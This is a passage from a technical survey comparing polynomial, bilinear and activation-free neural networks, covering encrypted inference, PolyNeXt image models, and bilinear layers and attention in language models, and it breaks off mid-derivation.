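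Low-degree polynomials often fail, and accumulating errors and unstable training are more likely causes than a loss of expressive power. *Activate Me!* (2025) argues that their expressive power diminishes as networks get deeper, but depth raises the degree of the whole network, and the 44-layer network in the table lost no accuracy.

Running such a network on an encrypted image can still take hours. Ling and colleagues report that MobileNetV2 took 11,259 seconds, just over three hours, on a single processor thread. They list 70.5% accuracy for this version, which uses slightly larger images. At that speed, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take almost 18 years, so they presumably measured accuracy by running the same polynomials without encryption.

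High-degree polynomials can approximate ReLU closely enough that the network need not be trained with low-degree ones, but they require more multiplications. *NPUFHE* (2026) uses a degree-59 polynomial on [−1, 1] in a 20-layer ResNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under encryption was 92.2%, 0.2 points below the unencrypted network. Each image required 19 rounds of bootstrapping and took 9.9 seconds on a specialised AI chip or 811 seconds on one processor core. *PAPER* (2025) instead combines low-degree polynomials with other changes to the network, which removes the need for bootstrapping.

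### Encrypted transformers

A transformer has more functions to replace, because softmax and normalisation are not polynomials either. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, which runs all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter language model on a server using encrypted data. It uses polynomials or repeated polynomial steps to approximate the inverse square root in RMSNorm, the exponential and division in softmax, and SiLU, which is Swish with β = 1. The product inside SwiGLU needs no replacement, since encrypted numbers can already be multiplied. A bilinear layer would therefore remove the need to approximate SiLU, but RMSNorm and softmax would still need approximations.

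The repeated steps reach a high degree with few multiplications. For the exponential in softmax, *MOAI* (2026) uses

eˣ ≈ (1 + x/2ʳ)^(2ʳ)

which takes r squarings. With r = 7 the degree is 128. The formula gives 0.366 at x = −1, where the true value is 0.368. At x = −300 it gives about 3 × 10¹⁶, although the true value is practically zero. For GELU, *MOAI* uses a polynomial of degree 23 that is valid from −20 to 10. *CGF-Softmax* (2026) rewrites softmax so that it needs no division, which reduces the number of successive multiplications.

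Controlling the range is harder in language models because a few tokens and a few vector entries have values far larger than the rest. Every value goes through the same polynomial, so these outliers raise the degree, and the amount of computation, for all of them. Fan and colleagues use two methods from earlier work to reduce the outliers. They put a fixed public prefix at the start of the text, which takes on the extreme values that the first tokens would otherwise have, and they rotate the hidden vectors to spread large entries over many others. They choose the intervals from sample texts, with a safety margin. Typical magnitudes were almost the same in two collections of text, but a prompt could still produce values outside the intervals.

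Speeds have improved quickly. Fan and colleagues took 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one graphics processor. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, processed a prompt with the same number of private tokens in 21.6 seconds on eight. They note that an earlier system built specially for this 8-billion-parameter model had taken 20 seconds. BERT-Base, a much smaller model, took 4.9 seconds on eight processors of a different type. The relative error in the larger model's final hidden vectors was 0.035%. This measures how faithfully the encrypted computation reproduces the original one, not how well a polynomial model would perform if trained from the start.

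Elkhatib and colleagues report up to 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for image transformers, with encrypted computation taking about a hundredth of a second. The transformer itself runs on unencrypted images and only the final classification step uses encrypted data, so this time is not comparable with those for a fully encrypted model.

### Language models trained with cubic substitutes

Polynomials can also speed up ordinary, unencrypted models. Graphics processors compute exponentials in special units that have not improved as fast as their matrix units. Hu (2026), in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs*, replaced several functions with short polynomial programs and trained language models on about 100 billion tokens. Each test compared one run using the original function with one using the substitute:

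| Function replaced | Original loss | Substitute's loss | Change | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU in a dense model | 2.626 | 2.705 | +0.079 | +2.7% |
| tanh that limits attention scores | 2.542 | 2.544 | +0.0025 | +2.9% |
| SiLU in routed experts | 2.153 | 2.156 | +0.0028 | +8.0% |
| Sigmoid used in place of softmax | 4.947 | 4.840 | −0.107 | +0.2% |

The polynomial that replaced tanh had degree 4, and the others had degree 3. Routed experts are alternative feed-forward layers, and the model uses only a few of them for each token.

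An increase of 0.079 in loss raises perplexity by about 8%, which is a large increase for a 2.7% gain in training speed. Surprisingly, a similar substitute barely raised the loss when used in the routed experts. But that model kept the original SiLU in its other feed-forward layers and used a larger batch, so the two tests differ in more than one way. Each test compared only one pair of runs, and only on training loss, so chance could also explain some of the differences. The improvement with sigmoid attention is weak evidence in favour of polynomials, because both runs had a perplexity above 120, far worse than the other models.

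These models are not polynomial. Hu's substitute for the sigmoid is

½ + sign(x)·p(|x|)

where p is a polynomial and the program first limits x to a fixed range. The formula for SiLU also uses the absolute value of x. Taking a sign, an absolute value or a limit requires a comparison, so each substitute consists of several polynomial pieces. The limits also prevent the runaway growth that makes true polynomials difficult to train. Normalisation remains in the models too, as does softmax in all but the sigmoid test. The runs therefore show how accurately a model needs to compute its activation functions, but not whether it can do without them.

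Hu also put degree-4 polynomials into models that other groups had already trained. In Qwen3 30B-A3B, which has routed experts, perplexity rose only from 7.648 to 7.655. In Qwen2.5 7B, a dense model, it rose from 8.7 to 198 with one set of coefficients and to about 299,000 with another of the same degree. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell by 0.5 points in the first case and 39.8 in the second. A polynomial that closely fits the activation function can therefore still make a trained model much worse.

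### Imitating ReLU and learning products

At degree 2, a polynomial activation function and a bilinear layer are closely related. A unit that applies the fitted quadratic p to a weighted sum w·x computes

3/32 + (w·x)/2 + 15(w·x)²/32

The last term is a squared neuron, and two squared neurons can reproduce any product in a bilinear layer. The unit's interaction matrix is 15wwᵀ/32, so the methods for interpreting a bilinear layer from its weights also apply here. A degree-4 activation adds interactions among up to four inputs, which a single matrix cannot represent. A clipped polynomial has no single set of coefficients for all inputs.

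A polynomial substitute for ReLU differs from a bilinear layer mainly in that it has to approximate a given function. Any departure from ReLU counts as an error, and reducing the error takes a higher degree or a narrower interval. In a bilinear layer, training chooses both factors of each product, and the layer computes that product exactly for inputs of any size. Both kinds of network need their values kept in range because large values can grow from layer to layer, but only the substitute also stops resembling the function it replaced when values leave the interval.

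The accuracy lost in these experiments therefore comes from replacing ReLU with an approximation, often combined with simpler pooling and limited precision. The experiments don't measure how much accuracy is lost by an architecture designed around products, such as the fully polynomial PolyNeXt image models.

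## Accuracy cost in image recognition

Removing the activation functions lowered the accuracy of early Π-net classifiers by several points, even on small images. By 2026, researchers had closed that gap on ImageNet for networks of up to about 57 million parameters, though they had changed much more than the nonlinearity. The newest activation-free models take roughly twice as long to process an image as standard models of the same size.

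### Regularised polynomial networks

On ImageNet, the Π-net without activation functions reached 65.3%, against 69.8% for ResNet-18, which is about the same size. Chrysos, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization of polynomial networks for image recognition*, kept the Π-net's eight quadratic blocks in sequence, which give a degree of 256, and concentrated on preventing overfitting and unstable training. Their R-PolyNet adds:

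- small random initial weights
- instance normalisation for most channels, which rescales each channel using the statistics of a single image
- max pooling between blocks
- DropBlock, which blanks out patches of the network's internal images during training
- label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence

R-PolyNet reached 70.2%, just above ResNet-18. A ResNet-18 with neither activation functions nor products reached only 20.5%. A denser variant, D-PolyNet, also multiplies in the outputs of earlier blocks, which raises the polynomial's degree to 588. It scored 70.1% on ImageNet with 8% fewer parameters than R-PolyNet.

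Some of the largest improvements came where training data was scarce. On a set of flower photographs with ten training images per class, the Π-net scored 82.6%, ResNet-18 87.7% and R-PolyNet 94.9%. But Chrysos and colleagues describe their ResNet as unregularised, so R-PolyNet's lead over it is partly due to regularisation. The exact combination of regularisation methods seems to matter less than using enough regularisation, since two other combinations worked about equally well on CIFAR-100.

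Max pooling also makes R-PolyNet weaker evidence than it appears that networks can do without activation functions. The larger of two numbers a and b is a + ReLU(b − a), so a network that uses max pooling still relies on ReLU's comparison with zero, applied to differences between neighbouring values instead of to each value separately.

The amount of computation R-PolyNet needs is also uncertain. In *Multilinear Operator Networks*, Cheng, Chrysos and colleagues (2024) measured it at 29.3 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations per image), whereas the original figure was 1.9, close to ResNet-18's 1.8. They attribute the difference to elementwise products and normalisation that earlier counting tools missed, but these operations usually need little computation, so they hardly explain a fifteenfold difference.

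### MONet and DTTN

Cheng and colleagues replaced the ResNet layout with a newer one that cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a token. The core layer of their network, MONet, computes

Y = C[(AX) ⊙ (BDX) + AX]

where the columns of X are the tokens. D shrinks each token's vector and B expands it again, which takes fewer weights than one full matrix. The added AX preserves the linear terms. To move information between positions, MONet shifts some of the channels to neighbouring patches, which is a linear operation. Two of these layers, with LayerNorm between them, form a block.

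The larger MONet reached 81.3% accuracy with 33 million parameters and 6.8 GFLOPs, and the smaller one reached 77.0% with 10 million parameters. DeiT-S, a standard image transformer, had scored 81.2% with 24 million parameters and 5.0 GFLOPs. The larger MONet therefore matched DeiT-S, but used over a third more parameters and computation.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, MONet's accuracy fell from 82.9% with two multiplicative layers in each block to 67.6% with one and 55.1% with none. Increasing the number of blocks from 6 to 16 raised accuracy from 78.3% to 82.9%. Widening the vectors from 384 to 512 numbers lowered it slightly, to 82.2%.

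Cheng and colleagues also used a small polynomial network to recover the equations of a simulated predator–prey system from 100 data points. The two populations, x and y, change at rates 1.56x − 1.12xy and −3.10y + 1.21xy, and the coefficients in the network's formula matched these to within about 0.00001. The equations are quadratic, so the task suited the network unusually well.

Nie (2025), in *Deep Tree Tensor Networks*, built a network called DTTN from blocks of the form

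x + P(f₁(x) ⊙ f₂(x))

where P is a linear projection. One branch filters the image and then mixes the channels, and the other does the same in the opposite order. The largest DTTN reached 82.4% with 36 million parameters and 12.3 GFLOPs.

Much of the progress since the Π-net came from longer training. The small DTTN without LayerNorm scored 71.8% after 90 passes through the training data and 77.2% after 300. The Π-net scored about 65% after 90 passes, so the extra training accounts for nearly half of the 12-point difference between the two networks. Better training also helped standard networks, raising ResNet-50 from 77.2% to 79.8%.

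*MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (Yu, Si and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvFormer, a newer family of standard image models. The smallest ConvFormer scored 83.0% with 27 million parameters and 3.9 GFLOPs. Three years later, the largest DTTN was 0.6 points less accurate, although it used three times the computation.

### StarNet keeps its activation functions

Each block of StarNet (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Rewrite the Stars*) applies ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6, to one of two branches and then multiplies the branches together. StarNet often appears in lists of polynomial networks because of this multiplication, but the activation function makes it closer to a gated linear unit.

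The largest StarNet has 7.5 million parameters and reached 78.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 75.6% with no activation functions after the first layer, and to 75.3% with activation functions but sums in place of the products. Products and activation functions were therefore about equally useful on their own, and using both was about three points better than using either alone.

In a plainer test network, removing the activation functions lowered accuracy by 1.2 points when the branches were multiplied, compared with 33.8 points when they were added. The advantage of multiplying over adding shrank as this network became wider, from 6.5 points at a width of 96 to 3.6 points at a width of 288. Ma and colleagues saw no such decline as it became deeper.

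### PolyNeXt's three modules

PolyNeXt, a family of image models by Wang and colleagues, uses the same template as ConvFormer and CAFormer. Each block contains a feed-forward layer and a module that moves information between positions, as in a transformer, and the network has four stages of decreasing resolution. ConvFormer uses convolutions to move information in all four stages, while CAFormer switches to attention in the last two. PolyNeXt has a matching version of each, CPolyNeXt and APolyNeXt.

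**PolyMLP** replaces the feed-forward layer. It is a bilinear layer with LayerNorm after the product:

W_o · LayerNorm((W_a x) ⊙ (W_b x))

**PolyConv** replaces the convolution and its activation function. It computes

h = W_in x
m = K_c(h) ⊙ flip(K_f(h))
y = W_out K(m)

where K_c, K_f and K are convolutions that filter each channel separately. K_c usually covers an area of 9 × 9 positions and K_f an area of 3 × 3, so each product combines broad context with fine detail. The flip reverses the order of the channels, which pairs each channel with a different one and makes the two factors less alike.

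**PolyAttn** replaces the exponential in softmax attention with the fourth power given earlier, (s · q·k + 1)⁴, and still divides by the sum. For two positions with scaled scores (s · q·k) of 0 and 1, the fourth powers are 1 and 16, so the weights are 6% and 94%, compared with 27% and 73% under softmax. Because the power is even, no weight is negative, but a score of −3 gets the same weight as a score of 1. PolyAttn also shares one projection between queries and keys and adds small convolutions to the queries, keys and values.

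### Keeping deep products stable

Products amplify differences in size. If each layer computes x + x², an input of 0.5 becomes 0.75, 1.31, 3.04, 12.2 and then 162 over five layers. Multiplying the squared term by 0.1 in each layer reduces the final value to 0.66. LayerNorm limits this growth in PolyNeXt, but Wang and colleagues still found that deep versions trained badly without further controls.

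Their most important remedy, which they call Sigmoid-Scale, makes each module's initial contribution small:

y = x + σ(λ)·f(x)

Here f is the module and λ is a learned number. PolyNeXt comes in four sizes. In the middle two, the initial value of λ is 0 for the first module in a group and ½ lower for each module after it. The initial multipliers σ(λ) are therefore 0.50, 0.38, 0.27 and so on, down to 0.03 for the eighth module. The sigmoid is applied to λ rather than to the data, so after training σ(λ) is a constant that the neighbouring weights can absorb.

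The multiplier's starting value affects accuracy more than the sigmoid does. In the smallest CPolyNeXt, replacing the sigmoid with an ordinary learned multiplier that had the same starting value lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. A standard alternative that learns one multiplier per channel lowered it by 0.8 points when the multipliers started at one millionth and by 12.8 points when they started at 1.

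PolyNeXt also groups its modules into cells, and each cell receives the outputs of the previous two:

x̃ = s₀ ⊙ x_{t−2} + s₁ ⊙ x_{t−1}

where s₀ and s₁ are learned. This gives gradients a shorter path through the network. Removing the two-input connection cost 0.6 points, and removing the LayerNorm that follows it cost 0.4.

With these controls, Wang and colleagues could use many more layers. The largest CPolyNeXt has the same channel widths as ConvFormer-M36 and almost the same number of parameters, but 96 pairs of modules instead of 36. If normalisation is ignored, it is a polynomial of degree at least 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Making the smallest model shallower and wider, with the same number of parameters, lowered its accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

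Training still needed care. Wang and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images instead of the 4,096 that Yu and colleagues had used. They also gradually increased the rate of dropout (the random removal of values during training), because a constant rate sometimes made the calculations fail.

### Accuracy at equal size

All models in this table were trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, at the same resolution. Wang and colleagues measured the speeds on one graphics processor.

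| Model | Parameters (millions) | GFLOPs | Accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvFormer-S18 | 27 | 3.9 | 83.0% | 2,325 |
| CPolyNeXt-S | 26 | 4.8 | 83.9% | 1,032 |
| ConvFormer-S36 | 40 | 7.6 | 84.1% | 1,369 |
| CPolyNeXt-B | 40 | 8.5 | 84.7% | 657 |
| ConvFormer-M36 | 57 | 12.8 | 84.5% | 975 |
| CPolyNeXt-L | 57 | 12.6 | 84.9% | 474 |
| CAFormer-S18 | 26 | 4.1 | 83.6% | 1,807 |
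| APolyNeXt-S | 26 | 5.3 | 84.3% | 917 |
| CAFormer-S36 | 39 | 8.0 | 84.5% | 1,019 |
| APolyNeXt-B | 41 | 9.3 | 84.9% | 580 |
| CAFormer-M36 | 56 | 13.2 | 85.2% | 761 |
| APolyNeXt-L | 57 | 13.3 | 85.2% | 447 |

With parameter counts held equal, removing the activation functions does not reduce accuracy in these comparisons. PolyNeXt is more accurate in five of the six pairs and equally accurate in the sixth.

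PolyNeXt's accuracy lead shrinks as the models grow, from 0.9 to 0.4 points for the convolutional versions and from 0.7 to zero for those with attention. The difference in computation also shrinks. CPolyNeXt-S uses 23% more computation than ConvFormer-S18, and APolyNeXt-S uses 29% more than CAFormer-S18, while the largest pairs are almost equal. Nearly doubling the computation from ConvFormer-S18 to ConvFormer-S36 adds 1.1 points. At that rate, the extra computation would account for about 0.3 points of CPolyNeXt-S's lead. Extra computation can't account for CPolyNeXt-L's 0.4-point lead, because that model uses slightly less than the ConvFormer it is compared with.

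The result reverses at equal speed, where the standard models are more accurate. ConvFormer-S36 is faster and more accurate than CPolyNeXt-S, and CAFormer-S36 is faster and more accurate than APolyNeXt-S. At about 1,000 images per second, the best standard model in the table scores 84.5%, compared with 83.9% for the best activation-free model. The smallest CPolyNeXt, with 6.4 million parameters, runs at about the same speed as ConvFormer-S18 but scores 2.8 points lower, at 80.2%.

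The extra depth probably causes most of this slowdown, because a graphics processor handles a few large operations more efficiently than many small ones. PolyNeXt needs this depth, though, because it loses accuracy when it is shallower and wider. The products themselves are not slow. When Ma and colleagues replaced StarNet's products with sums, the network ran no faster on a graphics processor or a phone, and only slightly faster on an ordinary processor. PolyNeXt does use 14% to 30% less memory for the pairs in the table.

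Wang and colleagues tested PolyNeXt only up to 57 million parameters, training on two workstation graphics processors without extra images. Yu and colleagues trained models with up to about 100 million parameters, where CAFormer reached 85.5%, and also pretrained models of that size on about 14 million images. These experiments don't show whether PolyNeXt would remain competitive at that size or with that pretraining.

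### Products or architecture

PolyNeXt differs from its rivals in depth, connections, convolutions and training as well as in its nonlinearity, so the table cannot show which of these differences accounts for its accuracy. Yu and colleagues also removed all mixing between positions from the blocks of the shared template, and a 73-million-parameter model still reached 80.4%. Mixing with fixed random weights in the last two stages raised this to 81.4%. A good score in this template is therefore only modest evidence for any particular mixing module.

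ConvFormer and CAFormer use StarReLU, an activation function that is almost a polynomial. It is a rescaled squared ReLU, s·max(0, x)² + b, with learned constants s and b. The smallest ConvFormer and CAFormer models scored 0.2 to 0.3 points higher with StarReLU than with GELU. Comparing these models with polynomial networks therefore largely means comparing squares of the positive part of a single projection with products of two projections.

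Wang and colleagues tested the nonlinearity more directly by changing one part of their smallest models at a time:

| Change | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| PolyMLP → standard layer with GELU | −0.1 to −0.4 |
| PolyConv → standard convolution with GELU | −0.9 |
| PolyAttn → standard attention | −1.3 |
| Fourth power in PolyAttn → softmax | −0.1 |
| All products → sums | −22.3 |

Replacing the whole attention module lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, but replacing only its polynomial with softmax lowered it by 0.1. The shared projection and added convolutions therefore contributed much more than the choice between a polynomial and softmax.

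The result for sums shows that products are essential to this network, but the version with sums still scored about 58%, with little nonlinearity left besides LayerNorm. The ResNet-18 without activation functions scored 20.5%, and its normalisation becomes linear after training. LayerNorm may therefore contribute substantially to PolyNeXt's accuracy, although the two networks differ in many other ways.

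Restoring an activation function around the products lowered PolyNeXt's accuracy by 0.4 to 1.0 points. The same experiment in StarNet gave the opposite answer:

| Position of the activation function | CPolyNeXt-T (GELU) | StarNet-S4 (ReLU6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 75.6% |
| On one factor | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| On both factors | 79.6% | 78.0% |
| After the product | 79.2% | 77.0% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to how each factor's gradient passes through the other factor. GELU is nearly flat for negative inputs, so it blocks some of those gradients, especially when applied after the product. This explanation fits the order of the last three rows, which is the same in both networks, but it doesn't explain why StarNet gains 2.8 points from an activation function on one factor.

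More likely, each network works best with the nonlinearity its designers built it around. PolyNeXt makes up for the missing activation functions with LayerNorm, carefully chosen starting values and many layers, while StarNet has none of these. A suitably designed network therefore doesn't need activation functions, but removing them from an existing network can still lower its accuracy substantially.

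### Swapping recipes and modules

Wang and colleagues also checked whether their training methods explained the results. They retrained the smallest ConvFormer and CAFormer, which came within 0.1 points of the published scores, and then exchanged parts of the training recipes:

| Model | Borrowed from the other family | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CPolyNeXt-S | optimiser | −0.2 |
| APolyNeXt-S | optimiser | −0.4 |
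| ConvFormer-S18 | regularisation | +0.1 |
| ConvFormer-S18 | optimiser | training collapsed, about 6% accuracy |
| CAFormer-S18 | whole recipe | −0.3 |

With ConvFormer's optimiser settings, CPolyNeXt-S would still score 83.7%, above the retrained ConvFormer's 82.9%. PolyNeXt's regularisation also barely helped ConvFormer, so a better training recipe is unlikely to explain PolyNeXt's whole lead. However, the swap was incomplete because the PolyNeXt models kept their own regularisation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that their recipe does not transfer directly to standard training pipelines.

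In the cleanest test, researchers put PolyConv and PolyAttn into CAFormer-S18, kept the rest of the architecture and the training recipe the same, and matched the computation and parameters. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Depth and training can't explain this gain, but it is small, and the new modules also add convolutions. CAFormer's feed-forward layers kept StarReLU, so the network still had activation functions.

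### Robustness and segmentation

A polynomial can be very inaccurate on inputs unlike its training data, so unusual images are a useful test. PolyNeXt did well on them without further training. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that mislead classifiers, CPolyNeXt-S scored 35.1%, compared with 25.3% for ConvFormer-S18.

The largest attention models, APolyNeXt-L and CAFormer-M36, make a fairer comparison because both score 85.2% on ordinary images. APolyNeXt-L scored 3.6 points higher on ImageNet-A, 2.3 higher on paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and 2.2 higher on sketches. Its error score on images with noise, blur and similar damage was slightly worse, at 42.9 against 42.6. Differences in regularisation could account for some of these results. LayerNorm also prevents the runaway growth that makes polynomials unreliable, and Wang and colleagues don't report these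 tests for their versions without it.

They also used the small models for segmentation, which labels every pixel with the object it belongs to. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. CPolyNeXt-S scored 50.6 and ConvFormer-S18 48.6, with nearly equal computation. APolyNeXt-S scored 49.9 and CAFormer-S18 48.9, but APolyNeXt-S needed limits on the size of its gradients to train stably. The PolyNeXt models led by more on this task than on classification.

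### Fully polynomial versions

The fully polynomial versions of PolyNeXt replace the divisors in LayerNorm and PolyAttn with stored averages, as described earlier. The substitute for LayerNorm has a separate mean and variance for each position in the image. The table includes two earlier networks, one of which simply omits LayerNorm:

| Network | With LayerNorm | Fully polynomial | Change (points) |
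|---|---|---|---|
| CPolyNeXt-T | 80.2% | 78.3% | −1.9 |
| APolyNeXt-T | 80.9% | 78.0% | −2.9 |
| CPolyNeXt-S | 83.9% | 82.7% | −1.2 |
| MONet-T | 77.0% | 77.7% | +0.7 |
| DTTN-S | 79.4% | 77.2% | −2.2 |

The attention model loses the most accuracy, probably because it also replaces the exact sum of each row of attention weights with an average. The convolutional design loses less in the larger model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The fully polynomial PolyNeXt models were also trained with different settings, so normalisation may not account for the whole difference. MONet's gain suggests that polynomial networks don't have to lose accuracy.

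The fully polynomial CPolyNeXt-S reaches 82.7% accuracy, only 0.3 points below ConvFormer-S18, though it uses more computation. Its accuracy is 5 points higher than the 77.7% that Diaa and colleagues obtained by putting degree-4 polynomials into ResNet-50. Designing a network around products has therefore produced much higher accuracy than using polynomials to imitate ReLU in an older network, although the newer architecture and training must account for part of the difference.

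Wang and colleagues have not yet run the model on encrypted data. CPolyNeXt-S performs about 130 of these products in sequence, so it would probably need repeated bootstrapping to reduce the noise. Its accuracy depends on this depth, but the bootstrapping would make it slow.

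## Accuracy cost in language models

In direct comparisons, language models with bilinear feed-forward layers need between almost no and roughly 10% more training to reach the same loss as models with SwiGLU. These comparisons only cover models of up to about 500 million parameters, and nobody appears to have published one at the size of the models people now use.

### What to hold equal

A comparison between two language models can hold up to four quantities equal:

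- parameters, which determine how much memory the model takes up
- training data, counted in tokens
- computation, counted in arithmetic operations
- time on particular hardware, which also depends on the software

At the same width, a bilinear layer and a SwiGLU layer have the same number of parameters and use almost the same amount of computation. They can still differ in how many training tokens they need and how long each training step takes. Replacing softmax attention can change all four quantities.

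### How a gap in loss converts into extra training

Even a difference of 0.01 in loss can take a lot of training to remove. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, express such differences as a compute-equivalent gain. A new method has a gain of f if it needs C/f operations to reach the loss that the old method reaches with C. They measured a gain of 1.17 for SwiGLU over GELU in a model with 3.6 million parameters.

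To relate loss to computation, they use the Chinchilla formula, a well-known fit to earlier language models. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, it gives

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If the developer divides the computation between N and D in the best way, reaching a loss of L takes about

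C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹/(L − 1.69)^6.5

operations. Suppose a standard model reaches a certain loss, and a polynomial model with the same computation ends up slightly higher. By this formula, the polynomial model needs the following extra computation to catch up:

| Standard model's loss | Gap of 0.01 | Gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 5% | 28% |
| 2.5 | 8% | 48% |
| 2.0 | 23% | 164% |

The same gap costs more to close in a better model, because less of its loss is still removable.

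These figures are rough. The constants come from one collection of text, and losses measured on different texts or with different tokenizers are not comparable. *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) uses a curve with no constant term, in which loss is proportional to C^−0.054. On that curve, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 20% more computation, so closing a gap of 0.01 at a loss of 2.0 would take 10% more computation instead of 23%.

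### Shazeer's comparison

Shazeer made the first comparison in transformers in 2020, holding parameters, data and computation equal. He trained models of about 220 million parameters to fill in missing stretches of web text, using about 34 billion input tokens in a full run. He also trained each design in four runs, each an eighth as long, to see how much the loss varied between them.

The table gives the loss for both lengths of training. The last three columns give scores after further training on language tasks. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD consists of questions about passages.

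| Feed-forward layer | Loss, short runs | Loss, full run | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 | 1.677 | 83.8 | 72.8 | 83.2 |
| GELU | 1.983 | 1.679 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 83.1 |
| GLU | 1.982 | 1.663 | 84.2 | 74.0 | 82.9 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 | 1.648 | 83.8 | 73.8 | 83.8 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 | 1.645 | 84.7 | 73.7 | 83.5 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 83.4 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 | 1.633 | 84.1 | 74.0 | 83.6 |

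The bilinear layer beat ReLU, GELU and the original gated linear unit. It was worse than GEGLU by 0.015 and SwiGLU by 0.012, or 1.5% and 1.2% in perplexity. In the short runs, it trailed SwiGLU by 0.016. That gap is unlikely to be chance, because each design had four short runs, with a standard deviation between 0.003 and 0.010. The difference of 0.003 from ReGLU in the full runs is too small to mean much, because each design had only one full run.

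The losses at the two training lengths also show roughly how much extra training would close the gaps between models. Training the bilinear model for eight times as many steps lowered its loss by 0.312, or about 0.104 per doubling. At that rate, it would need about 8% more steps to match SwiGLU and 10% more to match GEGLU, while the ReLU model would need about 20% more to match the bilinear one. The true figures near the end of training are probably somewhat higher, because each doubling usually lowers the loss by less than the one before.

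The layers are harder to rank by task scores. The bilinear model tied with ReLU on GLUE, beat it by 1.0 on SuperGLUE and had the highest SQuAD score. SwiGLU beat the bilinear model by 0.6 on GLUE and 0.8 on SuperGLUE but scored 0.4 lower on SQuAD. Earlier repeated runs of the same kind of model had standard deviations of 0.2 on GLUE, 0.4 on SuperGLUE and 0.3 on SQuAD. Shazeer fine-tuned each model once and reported its best result on each task, so differences of this size are weak evidence that one layer is better than another.

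These models have an encoder that reads the damaged text and a decoder that writes the missing parts, whereas most current language models have only a decoder and predict the next token. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) also tested a bilinear layer, under the name LiGLU, and again used only encoder–decoder models. Evidence on decoder-only models comes from later and mostly smaller experiments.

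### Equal data and equal time

Pearce and colleagues compared the layers in a six-layer decoder with about 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. All three versions had the same width. The losses were:

| Held equal | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

When trained on the same amount of data, the bilinear model had a loss 0.016 higher than SwiGLU's, which corresponds to about 1.6% higher perplexity. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer passes through the data. When trained for the same amount of time, the models had almost equal losses, because those with activation functions completed fewer training steps.

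The equal-data result is more likely to apply elsewhere than the equal-time result. An activation function adds very little arithmetic. In this model, each hidden unit takes 1,536 multiplications in the three matrices and one evaluation of Swish. The activation probably slowed training because the software handled it as a separate operation, writing the hidden values to memory and reading them back. Pearce and colleagues note that a more efficient program that combines operations could change the equal-time result.

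The share of training time saved should also shrink as models grow. With vectors of 4,096 numbers instead of 512, each hidden unit takes 12,288 multiplications but still only one evaluation of Swish. A large bilinear model would therefore save less than 6% of its training time, but there is no similar reason to expect it to need less extra data.

Pearce and colleagues say their results held at every size they tried, but give losses for only this one. They don't report repeated runs, so the 0.005 difference between the bilinear layer and ReGLU could be chance. The gap between the bilinear layer and SwiGLU is easier to believe because it is similar to the one Shazeer found in a larger model trained on different text.

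### Converting a trained model

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so Pearce and colleagues also tried removing the activation function from a trained one. They used TinyLlama-1.1B, which has SwiGLU layers and had been trained on 3 trillion tokens. The conversion works by lowering β, a constant in the Swish function, to 0, which turns SwiGLU into a bilinear layer.

The researchers lowered β linearly from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens, then trained the bilinear model on another 280 million. For comparison, they trained the original model on the same text with β fixed at 1, because the text differed from TinyLlama's original training data and some of the change in loss would have happened anyway.

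The converted model ended with a loss about 0.05 higher than the control's, which raises perplexity by about 5%. By the Chinchilla formula, a lasting gap of that size would take a lot of extra compute to close. But the gap was still shrinking when training stopped, and the conversion had used only about 1/7,500 as many tokens as the original training. The researchers used a single GPU and tried only one schedule for β, so a longer or better-planned conversion would probably narrow the gap further.

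The experiment shows that a billion-parameter model can still work after the activation functions are removed from its feed-forward layers. It doesn't measure how much accuracy a bilinear model of that size would lose if trained from the start, because this model's weights were first trained with SwiGLU, and 400 million tokens may not be enough for them to adapt. Even so, the increase of 0.05 was smaller than the 0.079 from Hu's cubic substitute for the same activation function.

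### Bilinear attention

A bilinear feed-forward layer leaves the softmax in attention untouched. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs replaced the softmax as well. Each token gets two queries and two keys, and the weight that token i gives to token j is the product of two scores:

yᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ) vⱼ

Here q and k are the first query and key, q′ and k′ are the second, and v is the value. This bilinear attention has no exponential and no division, so its weights can be negative and need not add up to one. Using the same query and key twice in Riggs's formula gives a simpler version that squares each score. The polynomial attention in PolyNeXt raises a single score to the fourth power and, unlike Riggs's, divides by the sum.

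Leaving out the softmax makes it possible to do the calculation in a different order. A product of two dot products equals one dot product of longer vectors:

(a·b)(c·e) = (a ⊗ c)·(b ⊗ e)

where a ⊗ c lists every entry of a multiplied by every entry of c. For a = (1, 2), b = (3, 1), c = (1, −1) and e = (2, 1), the left side is 5 × 1 = 5. The right side is (1, −1, 2, −2)·(6, 3, 2, 1) = 6 − 3 + 4 − 2 = 5.

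Applying this to attention gives

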